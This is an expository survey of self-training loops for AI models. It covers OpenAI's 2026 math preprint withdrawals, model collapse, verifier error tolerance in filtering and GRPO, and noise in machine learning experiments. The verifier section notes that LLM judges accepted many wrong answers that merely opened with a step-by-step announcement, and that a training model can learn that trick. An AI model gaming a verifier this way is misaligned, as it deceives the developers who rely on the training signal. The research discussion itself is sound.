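*OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (Retraction Watch, 2026) reported that OpenAI withdrew the three because of a sign error. The error invalidated an argument in one paper, and the other two relied on the same construction. OpenAI also revised 14 others, repairing proofs and clarifying hypotheses. Fakti's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* reports that OpenAI found the problems in an internal audit, while Infobae says outside experts found the error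 behind the withdrawals.

Later checks suggest that many of the errors are repairable. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) reports that OSVerify, a tool that uses language models to referee papers, found a nontrivial mistake in each of eleven OpenAI preprints on central problems, all missed by OpenAI's internal review. Experts confirmed the mistakes, but the main conclusions held after revision. Infobae reports that Andrew Sutherland of MIT expects most of the October results to be correct or fixable, with some possibly serious errors among those that have no Lean proof.

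The same notes give a reason not to rely on ordinary model reviews for the unformalized papers. In a separate project, GPT-6 Pro repaired a faulty proof, and three more reviews by ChatGPT and Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, found nothing wrong. OSVerify then found another error that broke the proof.

Opinions on the value of the release vary much more. Two of the manuscripts claim to prove the Haldane conjecture, which the physicist Hal Tasaki has worked on for almost 40 years. He sees the release as a sign of a historic turning point, according to Toyo Keizai's *研究活動はAIに奪われるのか､それとも加速するのか*. Roland Bauerschmidt of New York University called some of the texts AI garbage, Infobae reports. Another mathematician found the paper on one of his favourite problems so unintelligible that, as a journal editor, he would have thrown it away, according to Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left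 mathematicians in shock* (2026). These judgments are compatible, since a correct proof of an important theorem can be nearly useless to someone who wants to understand why the theorem is true.

Reuse is stronger evidence of value than first impressions. Xie looked for new lemmas and methods that might be useful beyond the papers they came from. One lemma, from a manuscript on a restricted type of three-layer logic circuit, led to a similar result for circuits with any fixed number of layers. This evidence is preliminary, because Xie has not yet published that proof and the survey's novelty assessments came from AI readings and literature searches.

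It is also unclear who chose the problems. According to Infobae, several mathematicians told Scientific American that some questions were so specific, or so contrary to what experts believed, that they suspected the model had posed them, not anyone at OpenAI. OpenAI did not answer the magazine's question about this. Sutherland wants the company to also publish the thousands of problems the model failed to solve. That would let outsiders judge how much of the apparent quality came from the model and how much from OpenAI's selection.

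Proof checkers thus filter out invalid proofs almost perfectly, but developers of theorem provers still depend on people or noisy scores to choose the problems. The provers described earlier mostly avoided this difficulty because people had already chosen the theorems in mathlib and written the competition problems. A training loop for machine learning research would also need a way to choose problems, as well as a substitute for Lean to check the answers.

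## Training on unfiltered output

The simplest alternative to checking outputs with Lean is not to check them. Training a model on everything it writes is equivalent to using a verifier that accepts every output, so the share of good outputs in the training data equals their share in the model's output. Repeating this process tends to lead to model collapse, because each round trains on a finite sample of the previous model's output and the resulting errors add up.

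### Refitting a normal distribution

A normal distribution is about the smallest model one can train on its own output, since it has only two parameters, the mean μ and the variance σ². The first round draws n samples from the real distribution and fits a normal distribution to them. Each later round discards the old samples, draws n new ones from the latest fit, and fits again.

The usual method, maximum likelihood, chooses the parameters that make the samples most probable. (Developers train language models on the same principle.) For a normal distribution, it sets the mean to the samples' average, x̄, and the variance to their average squared distance from x̄. This variance is slightly too small, because x̄ sits in the middle of whatever samples happened to come up, so they lie closer to it than to the true mean. The exact relation is

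$$\sum_{i=1}^{n}(x_i-\mu)^2=\sum_{i=1}^{n}(x_i-\bar x)^2+n(\bar x-\mu)^2$$

The left side has an expected value of nσ². The average of n samples has variance σ²/n, so the last term has an expected value of σ². That leaves (n − 1)σ² for the sum around x̄, and dividing by n gives the expected variance of the fit:

$$\mathbb{E}[\hat\sigma^2]=\frac{n-1}{n}\,\sigma^2$$

The expected variance shrinks by the same factor in every round. With 100 samples per round, it is 37% of the original after 100 rounds and 0.7% after 500.

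Meanwhile, each new mean equals the old one plus a random error whose variance is the current variance divided by n. Nothing corrects these errors, because the loop no longer uses the real data. The errors get smaller as the variance shrinks, and their expected squares add up to σ². The loop therefore ends with all its samples at a single value, typically about one original standard deviation from the true mean.

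Dividing by n − 1 instead of n corrects the bias, so the expected variance stays constant. But Suresh, Thangaraj and Khandavally prove in *Rate of Model Collapse in Recursive Training* (2024) that the variance still goes to zero with probability one. Each round multiplies the variance by a random factor that averages one, but a rise and a fall of the same percentage leave it smaller than before. For example, a 20% rise followed by a 20% fall leaves 96% of the original variance. The average stays constant because a few runs have very large variance while the rest shrink.

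The time this takes grows roughly in proportion to n, so a loop with a million samples per round would need something like a million rounds. Suresh and colleagues find a similar pattern in a table of word frequencies, the simplest model of language. Rare items, which statisticians call the tails of the distribution, disappear first. A word that occurs once in a large corpus has about a 37% chance of being absent from the next corpus of the same size, and a lost word cannot return. A word that occurs 100 times has at least a 63% chance of surviving 100 rounds.

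Real loops can lose variance much faster than this, because developers often don't sample from the model's exact distribution. Zibakhsh Shabgahi, Aghazadeh and colleagues point out in *FORTIFAI* (2025) that common text-generation methods favour probable continuations. If this bias cuts the variance by 10% per round, only 35% remains after ten rounds, however large n is.

### The first experiments on text and images

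Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024) made model collapse widely known with their *Nature* paper, *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*. They fine-tuned OPT-125m, a small language model from Meta, on a set of Wikipedia articles. The model then read the articles in blocks of 64 tokens and generated the next 64 after each block, which produced an artificial dataset the same size as the original. They fine-tuned the next model on that dataset and continued for nine generations. They ran the whole experiment five times.

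Perplexity on real articles was 115 before fine-tuning and 34 after fine-tuning on real text. Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely fragments the model is choosing among, so lower is better. Later generations trained without any original data were 20 to 28 points worse. When each generation also trained on a random 10% of the original data, the degradation was minor, though those models also made ten passes through the data instead of five.

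Given a passage about medieval church towers, the ninth-generation model produced a list of jackrabbits with tails of different colours. Even so, a perplexity of around 60 is far better than 115, so the models still learned part of the task from the generated text. Some of the narrowing probably came from generating the text with beam search, which looks for the most probable continuation instead of drawing one at random. The loops also produced erroneous passages that the original model would almost never have written.

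Alemohammad, Casco-Rodriguez and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Consuming Generative Models Go MAD*, studied image generators in three kinds of training loop. One used only synthetic images, another added them to a fixed set of real images, and a third also added new real images every round. According to *Self-Correcting Self-Consuming Loops for Generative Model Training* (2024), only the loop with new real images avoided degradation. In one experiment with a fixed set of real face photos, a standard measure of the distance between generated and real images doubled by the fifth round and then levelled off. Alemohammad and colleagues concluded that without enough new real data, either the quality or the diversity of the images would keep falling. They named the condition Model Autophagy Disorder, or MAD, after mad cow disease.

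### Replacing old data or adding to it

The main reply to these results is about whether the old data is kept. In the normal-distribution loop, and in the version of the *Nature* experiment with the larger losses, each round's output replaces all earlier data. In *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024) compared this with adding the new output to the old data. They trained language models of 9 to 125 million parameters from scratch on TinyStories, a collection of very simple children's stories. Each model wrote a new collection of the same size for the next round. Test error rose from round to round when the new stories replaced the old ones, and stayed level or fell when the researchers kept both.

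A model that generates the shapes of molecules behaved much the same way over eight rounds. The results were worse for an image model. When synthetic faces replaced the real ones, it ended up producing nearly the same face every time. Keeping all the data slowed the decline but didn't stop it, and the faces lost details such as glasses.

Even the "real" data in the language experiment were synthetic, because GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had written TinyStories, but they were good and stayed fixed. *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?* (2026) shows mathematically that, in a network of models that learn from one another, a model can train entirely on synthetic data without collapsing if the data come from a stable source. Contamination from an unstable source, however, can spread along the network.

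Gerstgrasser and colleagues explain the difference with linear regression, which predicts a number from d inputs by giving each input a weight. Every round supplies T examples with noise of variance σ². If each round's data replace the last, the expected error after n rounds is

$$E_{\text{replace}}=\frac{\sigma^2 d}{T-d-1}\times n$$

The fraction is the error of the first model, which saw only real data. Each later model copies its predecessor's weights and adds an independent error of the same expected size, so the total grows in proportion to n. If the data accumulate instead, the error is

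$$E_{\text{accumulate}}=\frac{\sigma^2 d}{T-d-1}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{1}{i^2}\;\le\;\frac{\sigma^2 d}{T-d-1}\times\frac{\pi^2}{6}$$

The i-th batch makes up only 1/i of the data when it arrives, so its noise moves the weights 1/i as much as it would alone and adds 1/i² as much to the squared error. The sum 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … never exceeds π²/6, or about 1.64. After 100 rounds, the error is 100 times the first model's if each batch replaces the earlier data, but less than 1.64 times if the batches accumulate. The larger quantity of data explains only part of this difference. If the researchers discard the real data but let the synthetic set grow at the same rate, the error still rises without limit, though only as fast as the logarithm of the number of rounds.

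The bound holds even as the share of real data falls towards zero. *When Models Don't Collapse* (2025) extends the result to maximum likelihood in general, under standard assumptions. It also constructs artificial cases outside those assumptions in which models collapse arbitrarily fast even though data accumulates.

Although the error is bounded, the final model in the regression example is up to 64% worse than one trained once on the real data, so the extra rounds only did harm. Accumulating data therefore limits the error without improving the model. OpenAI's loop with Lean accumulated its proofs, so it had this protection as well as a checker.

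### Can a small synthetic share do harm?

In *Strong Model Collapse*, Dohmatob, Feng and colleagues (2024) argue that mixing in real data does not solve the problem, and that as little as 1% synthetic data can cause collapse. They also use linear regression, but with a single training set in which a share p of the examples follows a slightly wrong rule. As the amount of data grows, the fitted weights approach an average of the two rules that differs from the true rule by p times the gap between them, so the squared error approaches p² times the squared gap. More data can't lower this limit if the synthetic share stays the same.

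For p = 1%, the floor is one ten-thousandth of the squared gap. If the noise in the real data is about as large as the gap, the floor becomes the main source of error only beyond roughly 10,000 examples per weight. This is a serious problem for a developer who relies on ever larger datasets to improve a model, but it does not make the model produce gibberish. Dohmatob and colleagues report that experiments with small language models agree with the theory. They also report that the effect can be worse in larger models, although this may reverse once a model has more parameters than examples.

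The result in *Strong Model Collapse* is compatible with the π²/6 bound because the two analyses assume different kinds of error. In the accumulating loop, each batch adds new random errors that partly cancel. In *Strong Model Collapse*, all the synthetic examples are wrong in the same direction, so averaging over more of them doesn't remove the error. Research text could easily contain both kinds of error. For example, a model that consistently overrates one family of methods would write thousands of papers with the same slant.

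Zibakhsh Shabgahi and colleagues trained Llama and Gemma models in six stages on a growing dataset. They added new human text at each stage, but the human share of the data fell from 100% to about 15%. They did not reliably see collapse with fewer than six stages. Their setup was harsher than accumulation, however, because the latest model rewrote all the older text at every stage.

### Eight definitions of collapse

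Part of the dispute is over what "model collapse" means. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, reviewed 28 papers and found eight definitions. Some define collapse as a rise in error on real data, which can mean any rise, a catastrophic rise or a rise without limit. Others define it as a change in the model's distribution, which may lose its variance, its tails or whole categories, or gain things that never occurred in the real data. Another definition, which Dohmatob, Feng and colleagues (2024) use in *A Tale of Tails*, is a change in how much a model improves with more data.

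Whether the doubled error in the face experiment counts as collapse depends on how collapse is defined. Alemohammad and colleagues counted it as collapse because the error had increased. Gerstgrasser and colleagues concluded from the same graph that collapse had been avoided, since the error had levelled off.

The definition of collapse can also shift within one paper. Shumailov and colleagues define it as a loss of the tails, followed by convergence to a distribution that barely resembles the original. They also prove that, for a normal distribution fitted with the unbiased variance estimator, the distance between the fit and the original grows without limit. Schaeffer and colleagues point out that this growth comes from the fitted mean moving away from the original mean, not from the loss of the tails.

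Schaeffer and colleagues conclude that catastrophic collapse is unlikely for models trained on the web, where synthetic text adds to the existing text rather than replacing it. They expect some loss of rare material but don't know how much. Two of the four authors had also worked on *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, so their conclusion is not neutral, but their argument about the web is sound. It applies less well to a self-training loop, whose developers choose the data and may well train each round only on the newest outputs. Their estimate that total collapse would take trillions of models also applies less well, because it assumes a quadrillion fragments of text, while a loop might use a few thousand samples per round.

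More practical definitions of collapse specify a particular loss within a particular period. *Predicting Rare-Mode Collapse in Recursive Generative Training from Single-Generation Calibration* (2026) estimates the chance that a model's coverage of a rare category falls below a set fraction of its original level within a given number of rounds. In a research loop, the rare category could be an unusual kind of idea.

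### Papers without a verdict

Suppose developers ask a model to write 1,000 papers on whether a new optimizer beats an old one, without running either, and then train the next model on all of them. If each paper has a 30% chance of concluding that the new optimizer is better, about 300 will reach that conclusion, and so will about 30% of the next model's papers, give or take a percentage point or two. The first model's papers would have been the same whichever optimizer was better, because they depend only on the model's parameters and some random numbers.

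Over many rounds, the share of papers favourable to the optimizer drifts up and down until it reaches zero or 100%, where it stays. In Suresh and colleagues' analysis of this kind of yes-or-no loop, the chance of ending at 100% equals the starting share, here 30%. The outcome does not depend on whether the favourable papers are right.

Keeping the human literature in the training data would hold the share near its starting point but would add no new evidence. *Self-Improving Diffusion Models with Synthetic Data* (2024) describes the same limit for image models, where loops that avoid runaway decline have typically levelled off no better than the first model when a fixed set of real data is the only outside information. Writing out the consequences of what it already knows may still help a language model by making that knowledge easier to use, but it can't settle a question that depends on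 an experiment nobody has run.

Unlike the papers' results, the result of that experiment would depend on which optimizer is better. Outside information can turn decline into improvement. In *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification*, Yi, Liu and colleagues (2025) trained an image model on 500 handwritten digits, then retrained it on its own output for 40 rounds. The digits degraded badly without a filter, but with an outside verifier they became clearer than at the start.

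## How much error in a verifier a training loop can bear

A training loop can improve a model even if some of the verifier's verdicts are wrong. How much error the loop can tolerate depends less on how often the verifier errs than on whether it keeps making the same mistakes. Random errors mostly slow improvement, but a systematic error can eventually dominate what the model learns.

### The odds rule

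Suppose developers sample a very large number of outputs, keep the ones that the verifier accepts, and refit the model so that its new outputs have exactly the same mix as the accepted ones. The easiest quantity to follow is the odds, meaning the number of good outputs for every bad one. The verifier keeps a share t of the good outputs and a share f of the bad ones, so each round multiplies the odds by t/f. If the good share starts at g₀, then after n rounds

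$$\frac{g_n}{1-g_n}=\frac{g_0}{1-g_0}\left(\frac{t}{f}\right)^{n}$$

If 1% of a model's outputs are good, the odds of a good output are 1 to 99. If the verifier accepts 90% of good outputs and 10% of bad ones, each round multiplies the odds by nine, and the good share rises to 8%, 45% and 88% after one, two and three rounds. If it accepts 60% of good outputs and 50% of bad ones, the factor is only 1.2, and the good share takes 26 rounds to pass half. The good share approaches 100% in both loops, but few developers could wait for the slower one. Eight rounds, the number OpenAI ran with Lean, would raise the slower loop's good share from 1% to about 4%.

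The speed of this loop depends on the ratio t/f, not on the difference t − f (Youden's J). A strict verifier that accepts 10% of good outputs and 1% of bad ones has a J of only 0.09, but it multiplies the odds that an output is good by ten. A lenient one that accepts every good output and 91% of bad ones has the same J but multiplies those odds by only 1.1. The strict verifier requires more samples because it accepts about 1% of the first round's outputs, compared with 11% for the verifier with rates of 0.9 and 0.1. This is worthwhile when outputs are easy to generate and check.

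Repeating the check also helps if its errors are independent. When developers run the verifier twice and keep only what passes both times, rates of 0.9 and 0.1 become 0.81 and 0.01, so one round improves the odds as much as two did before.

Stricter filtering doesn't always help, even if the verifier is perfectly accurate. *Statistical Analysis of Synthetic Data with Verification* (Sheen and Zhou, 2026) studies a linear regression model that trains on its own answers. The verifier knows the true answers and rejects any that are off by more than a set distance. Reducing this distance makes the accepted answers more accurate but leaves fewer of them. When only some of the model's parameters can change, the model's error first falls and then rises as the filter gets stricter.

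The model's answers also have to vary. If they hardly vary, the filter tends to pass questions the model already answers well, and the model learns little. In Sheen and Zhou's analysis, adding a moderate amount of randomness can therefore reduce the final error. If the filter is strict enough relative to this randomness and all the parameters can change, each round shrinks the contribution of the initial error by a constant factor.

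### What a blind spot does

The odds rule assumes that all bad outputs have the same chance of passing. Suppose instead that 0.1% of the model's original outputs fall into a blind spot. They might be papers that compare a carefully tuned new method with an untuned old one, and the verifier accepts every one of them. It still accepts 90% of good outputs, which make up 1% of the total, and 10% of ordinary bad ones, which make up the other 98.9%. After n rounds, the three kinds occur in the proportions

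$$0.01\times 0.9^{n}\;:\;0.989\times 0.1^{n}\;:\;0.001\times 1^{n}$$

for good, ordinary bad and blind-spot outputs respectively.

| Rounds completed | Good | Ordinary bad | Blind spot | Share the verifier would accept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0% | 98.9% | 0.1% | 11% |
| 1 | 8.3% | 90.8% | 0.9% | 17% |
| 2 | 42.7% | 52.1% | 5.3% | 49% |
| 3 | 78.6% | 10.7% | 10.8% | 83% |
| 4 | 85.7% | 1.3% | 13.1% | 90% |
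| 10 | 77.7% | 0.0% | 22.3% | 92% |
| 22 | 49.6% | 0.0% | 50.4% | 95% |
| 40 | 12.9% | 0.0% | 87.1% | 99% |

The good share peaks at about 86% after four rounds and falls below half by round 22. Developers who watched only the acceptance rate would see it rise throughout.

Measuring the verifier's error rates beforehand would not have revealed the problem either. At the start, the blind spot raises the overall false positive rate only from 10% to about 10.1%, and a random sample of 1,000 outputs contains only one example of it. After four rounds, the verifier is unchanged, but nearly all the remaining bad outputs come from the blind spot, so the false positive rate on current outputs is 92%. That is higher than the true positive rate, so J is now slightly negative.

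The loop moves towards whichever kind of output the verifier accepts most often. If the verifier accepted 90% of both good and blind-spot outputs, the original ratio of ten good outputs to one blind-spot output would persist, and the good share would level off at 91%. If it accepted only 80% of blind-spot outputs, they would slowly disappear. In the original example, repeating the check makes things worse, because blind-spot outputs pass both times while only 81% of good outputs do.

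Real verifiers have blind spots like this. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (Cai, Wang and colleagues, 2025) cites tests in which language models used as judges, including GPT-4o, accepted 35% to 67% of wrong answers that began by announcing a step-by-step solution. A model in training can learn to write such an opening much more easily than it can learn mathematics.

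### Random errors in reinforcement learning

GRPO also makes rejected outputs less probable, so the odds rule doesn't apply to it directly. Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, derive the corresponding rule. Let p be the probability that the model's answer to a certain prompt is bad. Good answers earn an average reward of t and bad ones an average of f, so the overall average is q = t − Jp. Every reward is either zero or one, which makes the standard deviation σ = √(q(1 − q)). GRPO divides by this standard deviation, so the average advantage of good answers is J/σ higher than that of bad ones. With small steps, and ignoring the sampling noise of finite groups, p changes at the rate

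$$-\,\eta\,\frac{J}{\sigma}\,\bigl[p(1-p)\bigr]^2$$

where η is the learning rate. The factor p(1 − p) appears twice. Training needs both good and bad answers to compare, which accounts for one factor. The other is there because a probability close to zero or one barely responds to a given change in the parameters.

Everything in this formula except J is positive, so the sign of J decides the direction of change. Bad answers become steadily rarer when J is above zero and take over when it is below zero. At zero, nothing changes on average. According to Rad and colleagues, when J is positive, noise slows training but the model should still end up in the same place. They estimate that a J of 0.5 roughly doubles the number of steps.

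Verifier errors delay training more when good answers are rare. By the same formula, a verifier that accepts 90% of good answers and 10% of bad ones trains a model 80% as fast as a perfect verifier when half the answers are good, but only about a quarter as fast when 1% are. Rarity slows training even with a perfect verifier, which raises the probability of a good answer about 127 times faster when 50% of answers are good than when 1% are.

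If the model never produces a good answer, p is 1 and the formula gives a rate of change of zero, however accurate the verifier is. The odds rule gives the same result, since zero odds multiplied by any factor are still zero. Rad and colleagues conclude that RLVR can strengthen solutions the model already produces occasionally but can't reliably add new ones. A language model gives some tiny probability to any text, but a solution that appears once in a billion attempts is effectively absent. The formula treats each prompt separately. In real training, learning to solve one problem can make another solvable, which is how the theorem provers reached harder statements.

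"Rate, not fate" also needs qualifying because many developers add a penalty for moving too far from the starting model. Rad and colleagues show that training then stops where the penalty balances the reward. A lower J weakens the reward's effect, so noise changes where such a model ends up.

To test the theory, the researchers trained Qwen2.5-3B, a small model from Alibaba, on about 10,000 Python problems. They flipped some of the test suites' verdicts at random to produce chosen error rates. They trained each version five times, for 1,410 steps each time, and measured pass@1 on 594 other problems. Before this training, the model solved about 12.8% of them.

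| True positive rate | False positive rate | J | Pass@1 after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0.0 | 1.0 | 20.8% |
| 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.7 | 18.6% |
| 0.3 | 0.0 | 0.3 | 16.0% |
| 1.0 | 0.7 | 0.3 | 14.6% |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.0 | 13.4% |
| 0.5 | 0.6 | −0.1 | 0.2% |

The threshold at J = 0 is clear, and even a slightly negative J destroyed almost all of the model's ability. The evidence that noisy training reaches the same final accuracy is weaker. Noisier verdicts led to lower scores at the end of the runs, which were too short to show whether the gap would close.

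Of the two verifiers with a J of 0.3, the one that made only false negatives produced the better model. Rad and colleagues say that this supports their prediction about late training, but that prediction implies that the verifier with only false positives should have done better. Their main formula explains the result better. At the untrained model's success rate, J/σ is about 1.6 for the verifier with only false negatives and 0.7 for the one with only false positives, because false positives add far more variance when most answers are wrong. So when good outputs are rare, false positives harm GRPO more than false negatives do, as in the refitting loop.

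Feng, Dohmatob and colleagues (2025) found a related threshold for supervised training in *Beyond Model Collapse*. According to Sheen and Zhou, Feng and colleagues determined which acceptance rates for correct and incorrect labels let a classifier become as accurate as possible. Yi and colleagues describe this result as a sharp transition from complete failure to perfect accuracy, in a model where the errors in the synthetic labels are independent and random.

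### Systematic errors

Yi and colleagues analyse a verifier that can have a systematic error. It filters generated data for a linear regression model, accepting an answer if it is close enough to the verifier's own prediction. The weights behind the verifier's predictions, which they call its knowledge center, may differ from the true ones. They prove that if the number of accepted examples keeps growing from round to round, the model's weights converge to the verifier's rather than the true ones. They converge faster when the verifier is stricter.

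An example with a single number shows how this happens. Suppose the true value is 10, and the model's answers vary around its current estimate with a standard deviation of 1. The verifier accepts any answer within 2 of 10.5, and each round sets the new estimate to the average of the accepted answers. Starting from 8, and with a very large number of samples, the estimate rises to 9.1, 9.6, 9.8 and 10.0 over four rounds. The developers should stop there, but they can't tell that from the verdicts. After two more rounds, the estimate is 10.2 and still moving towards 10.5.

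Filtering improves the model early on because a model fitted to a small amount of data has a large random error, and the filter removes much of that error even if the filter is centred slightly away from the true value. With an unbiased verifier, the estimate would keep improving towards the true value. If the verifier is slightly biased, the gains level off or partly reverse, and if it is badly biased, the model can end up worse than it started.

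Yi and colleagues' earlier experiment with handwritten digits followed this pattern. Their verifier was a network trained to tell real digits from generated ones, and they kept the 10% of images it rated most realistic. With the best verifier, which was trained on 60,000 real images, the loop reduced the distance between generated and real images to 21.2, compared with 17.6 for a model trained directly on all 60,000. The loop had therefore transferred much of the verifier's information about real digits to a model trained directly on only 500 real images. With weaker verifiers, the improvement stopped earlier, and some verifiers made the images worse.

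Scores rose at first and then levelled off in text as well. A language model with 135 million parameters wrote summaries of news articles and was retrained for 15 rounds on the 12.5% that shared the most words with human summaries. An unfiltered loop showed no real improvement.

### Why the two theories agree

In Rad and colleagues' theory, a verifier only has to beat chance, while in Yi and colleagues' theory, any bias in the verifier eventually stops the improvement. Both can be right because they assume different kinds of error. The first theory assumes that all wrong answers have the same chance of passing, so selection doesn't make any of them more common relative to the others. The second assumes that the verifier favours particular wrong answers, so the model becomes more likely to produce them with every round.

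The blind-spot example contains both effects. In the early rounds the loop mainly removes ordinary bad outputs, and the good share rises almost as the odds rule predicts. It starts to fall when J, measured on the current outputs, drops below zero. Rad and colleagues' formula allows for error rates that change during training, so it covers this case too, but a J measured at the start doesn't predict the outcome. (A verifier that itself changes with the model creates further problems, which a later section covers.)

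In the earlier comparison of two optimizers, another run will usually expose a lucky starting point, because that error is random. If the old optimizer has bad default settings, the error is systematic, and more runs only make the wrong conclusion look more certain.

### Correcting for known error rates

Developers who know the two error rates can compensate for random errors. Cai and colleagues replace each reward r, which is zero or one, with

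$$\frac{r-f}{t-f}$$

If a verifier accepts good outputs at a rate of 0.6 and bad ones at a rate of 0.5, the corrected reward is 5 for an accepted output and −5 for a rejected one. Good outputs then average 0.6 × 5 − 0.4 × 5 = 1 and bad ones average zero, just as they would with a perfect verifier. But the reward for any single output is much noisier, so the developers need many more outputs to detect the difference. The correction also can't fix errors that the verifier consistently misses, because it gives every accepted output the same reward.

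Cai and colleagues also devised a version that needs only the false negative rate, and tried it with real verifiers on mathematics problems. Their main verifier was a program that compares the final answer with a known one. Such programs rarely accept a wrong answer but often reject a correct one that is written in an unusual way. They had a small language model recheck a sample of the program's rejections, and estimated the false negative rate from the results. Training with this correction raised Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B's average score on six benchmarks from 20.3% to 33.7%, compared with 31.6% without the correction.

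Using a language model as the only judge gave worse results than using the program for all four models. Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B still improved, to 27.0%, but Llama-3.2-3B fell from 12.6% before training to 8.7%. Training with the program instead raised Llama to 15.9%.

Another test simulated errors that depend on how an answer is written. The verifier accepted 95% of correct answers in a standard format, 55% of correct answers in other formats, such as decimals, and 20% of wrong answers. J, the acceptance rate for correct answers minus the rate for wrong ones, was therefore 0.75 for the standard format and 0.35 for the others. Although both values were positive, training on these verdicts lowered the Qwen model's average score from 20.3% to 17.6%.

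Neither the odds rule nor Rad and colleagues' formula predicts this decline, since every kind of correct answer was more likely to pass than a wrong one. The two corrected versions reached 31.2% and 31.9%, but they also skip GRPO's usual normalization, so it isn't clear that the corrected error rates made the difference. The experiment doesn't establish what caused the decline, but it suggests that performance can fall in practice even when J is well above zero.

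### Noisy tests and judges on code

The most encouraging results come from Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*. They trained Qwen3 8B with GRPO on 374 simple Python problems, each with three tests, and evaluated it on 90 others. In their main experiment, they sometimes swapped passes and failures in the test results for a whole group of answers to the same problem.

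Late in training, the model's average test score was 0.890 with correct verdicts, 0.884 with verdicts reversed in 20% of groups, 0.870 at 30% and 0.806 at 40%. The 95% intervals for the differences from correct verdicts are wide, running from a loss of 2.9 percentage points to a gain of 1.8 at 20%, and from a loss of 4.2 to a gain of 0.2 at 30%. They cover only the variation between training runs on the same 90 problems, not how results might differ on other problems.

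Reversing the verifier's verdicts on a whole group of answers is mild noise. It changes the sign of every advantage in the group, so with 20% of groups reversed, the average update still points in the right direction and is 60% as large. It also does no harm when all the answers are wrong, because they all pass and every advantage is zero. A real verifier is more likely to accept just one of them, and GRPO then reinforces that answer strongly.

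Plesner and colleagues also tested this kind of noise, at a rate of 10%. Reversing the results of individual programs lowered the final score from 0.884 to 0.863, and reversing individual test results lowered it to 0.852. Reversing whole groups lowered it only to 0.883. They ran each kind of individual error only twice, but the results suggest that the tolerance of 20% to 30% doesn't apply to ordinary mistakes.

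Repetition also helped. By the last evaluation, a run had gone through the training problems about 33 times, with new random errors each time, so the errors had many chances to cancel out. Few developers could run 33 passes if each verdict required a long experiment. The simulated errors also exclude persistent blind spots, as Plesner and colleagues point out.

An experiment with more realistic errors replaced the tests with a judge that read each program and predicted whether it would pass. The best score during training was 0.900 with real tests, 0.871 with a 30-billion-parameter judge and 0.704 with a 4-billion-parameter judge. All three were well above the untrained model's 0.487, so even the smaller judge helped for a while.

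With the 4-billion-parameter judge, the real score peaked early and then fell to 0.652, while the judge's own scores kept rising. This looks like over-optimization, although the two scores come from different sets of problems. Both judges accepted more than 90% of the programs that passed the tests, but the smaller one had lower precision: a larger share of the programs it accepted were wrong. That fits the other evidence about false positives. However, each judge had only one training run and graded only the programs of the model it was training, so the comparison can't isolate the cause.

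### Gains from wrong rewards

According to Plesner and colleagues, Shao, Li and colleagues found in *Spurious Rewards* (2025) that Qwen models can learn mathematics from incorrect reward signals, but Zhu and Kang replied in *Noisy Data Is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) that noise does hurt performance.

If J is zero, the verdicts contain no information about which answers are right, so any lasting gain must have another source. In Plesner and colleagues' experiment, one such source was a penalty for answers without a properly marked block of code, which the noise didn't affect. The model could therefore learn to present its code correctly even though the verdicts on the code itself were useless. When the researchers reversed half of the groups, the model's best score still averaged 0.60, compared with 0.49 before training, although the average had fallen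 to 0.36 by the end. An improvement after training doesn't by itself show that a verifier works, so developers need to compare it with a run that uses random verdicts.

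## What the result of a machine learning experiment certifies

The closest counterpart to Lean in machine learning research is the experiment. As in the earlier comparison of two optimizers, a training run yields a single score, while the claim under test is much broader. The run is therefore a measurement of how much the new method improves results in general, with two kinds of error:

$$y=\Delta+b+\varepsilon$$

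Here y is the measured improvement over a baseline and Δ is the true improvement. The bias b recurs whenever someone repeats the experiment in the same way, and ε is a random error. Averaging n independent runs divides the variance of ε by n but leaves b unchanged.

| Source of error | Typical mistake | Does repetition help? |
|---|---|---|
| Random seeds | False positives and false negatives | Yes |
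| Untuned baseline | False positives | No |
| Faulty implementation | Mostly false negatives | Only with newly written code |
| Repeated selection on one validation set | False positives | Only with fresh data or seeds |
| Failure to carry over to larger models or other data | False positives, and false negatives for ideas that need scale | No |
| Metric that misses the aim | False positives and false negatives | No |

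(A validation set consists of examples that developers keep out of training and use to compare methods.)

### Seeds and test questions

A seed is the number from which a program generates its random choices, such as a model's initial parameters and the order of its training data. Researchers have no reason to prefer one seed to another, but the choice can move a score by several points. *Assessing the Macro and Micro Effects of Random Seeds* (2025) reports fine-tuning results for five seeds on standard language tasks. On the least stable task, accuracy had a standard deviation of about 4.3 points (a variance of 18.2). In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026), repeating the same training recipe with new seeds caused about twice as much variation as the ±3.4 points from having only 1,000 test questions.

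Even a finished model's score on a short test can be unstable. *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (2025) reports standard deviations of 5 to 15 points when the same models answered mathematics problems with 20 different seeds. One of the tests has 30 problems, so one more correct answer adds about 3 points.

Results from pretraining, the long initial phase of training on general text, can vary less between runs. *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (2026) tests whether a 3-billion-parameter model benefits from training on artificial strings of brackets first. Across three seeds, the baseline's average score ranged from 54.0 to 54.5, and the gain over the baseline run with the same seed ranged from 1.7 to 1.9 points. But on a grammar benchmark the effect ranged from −0.3 to +0.9, so an experiment with only one seed could have found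 either harm or benefit.

Small improvements take many runs to detect. To detect a real improvement 80% of the time (a power of 80%) with a false positive rate of 5%, researchers need about 12.4(σ/Δ)² runs of each method, where Δ is the size of the improvement and σ is the standard deviation between runs. That is 13 runs of each method for an improvement as large as σ, and 50 for one half as large.

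Repeating an experiment with new seeds doesn't correct for an unrepresentative choice of test questions. *VANTAGE-Bench* (2026) reports a standard deviation of less than half a point over three runs of a vision model, but identifies the choice of test questions as the dominant source of uncertainty. The standard deviation across runs on the same questions doesn't include that uncertainty.

### Weak baselines and faulty code

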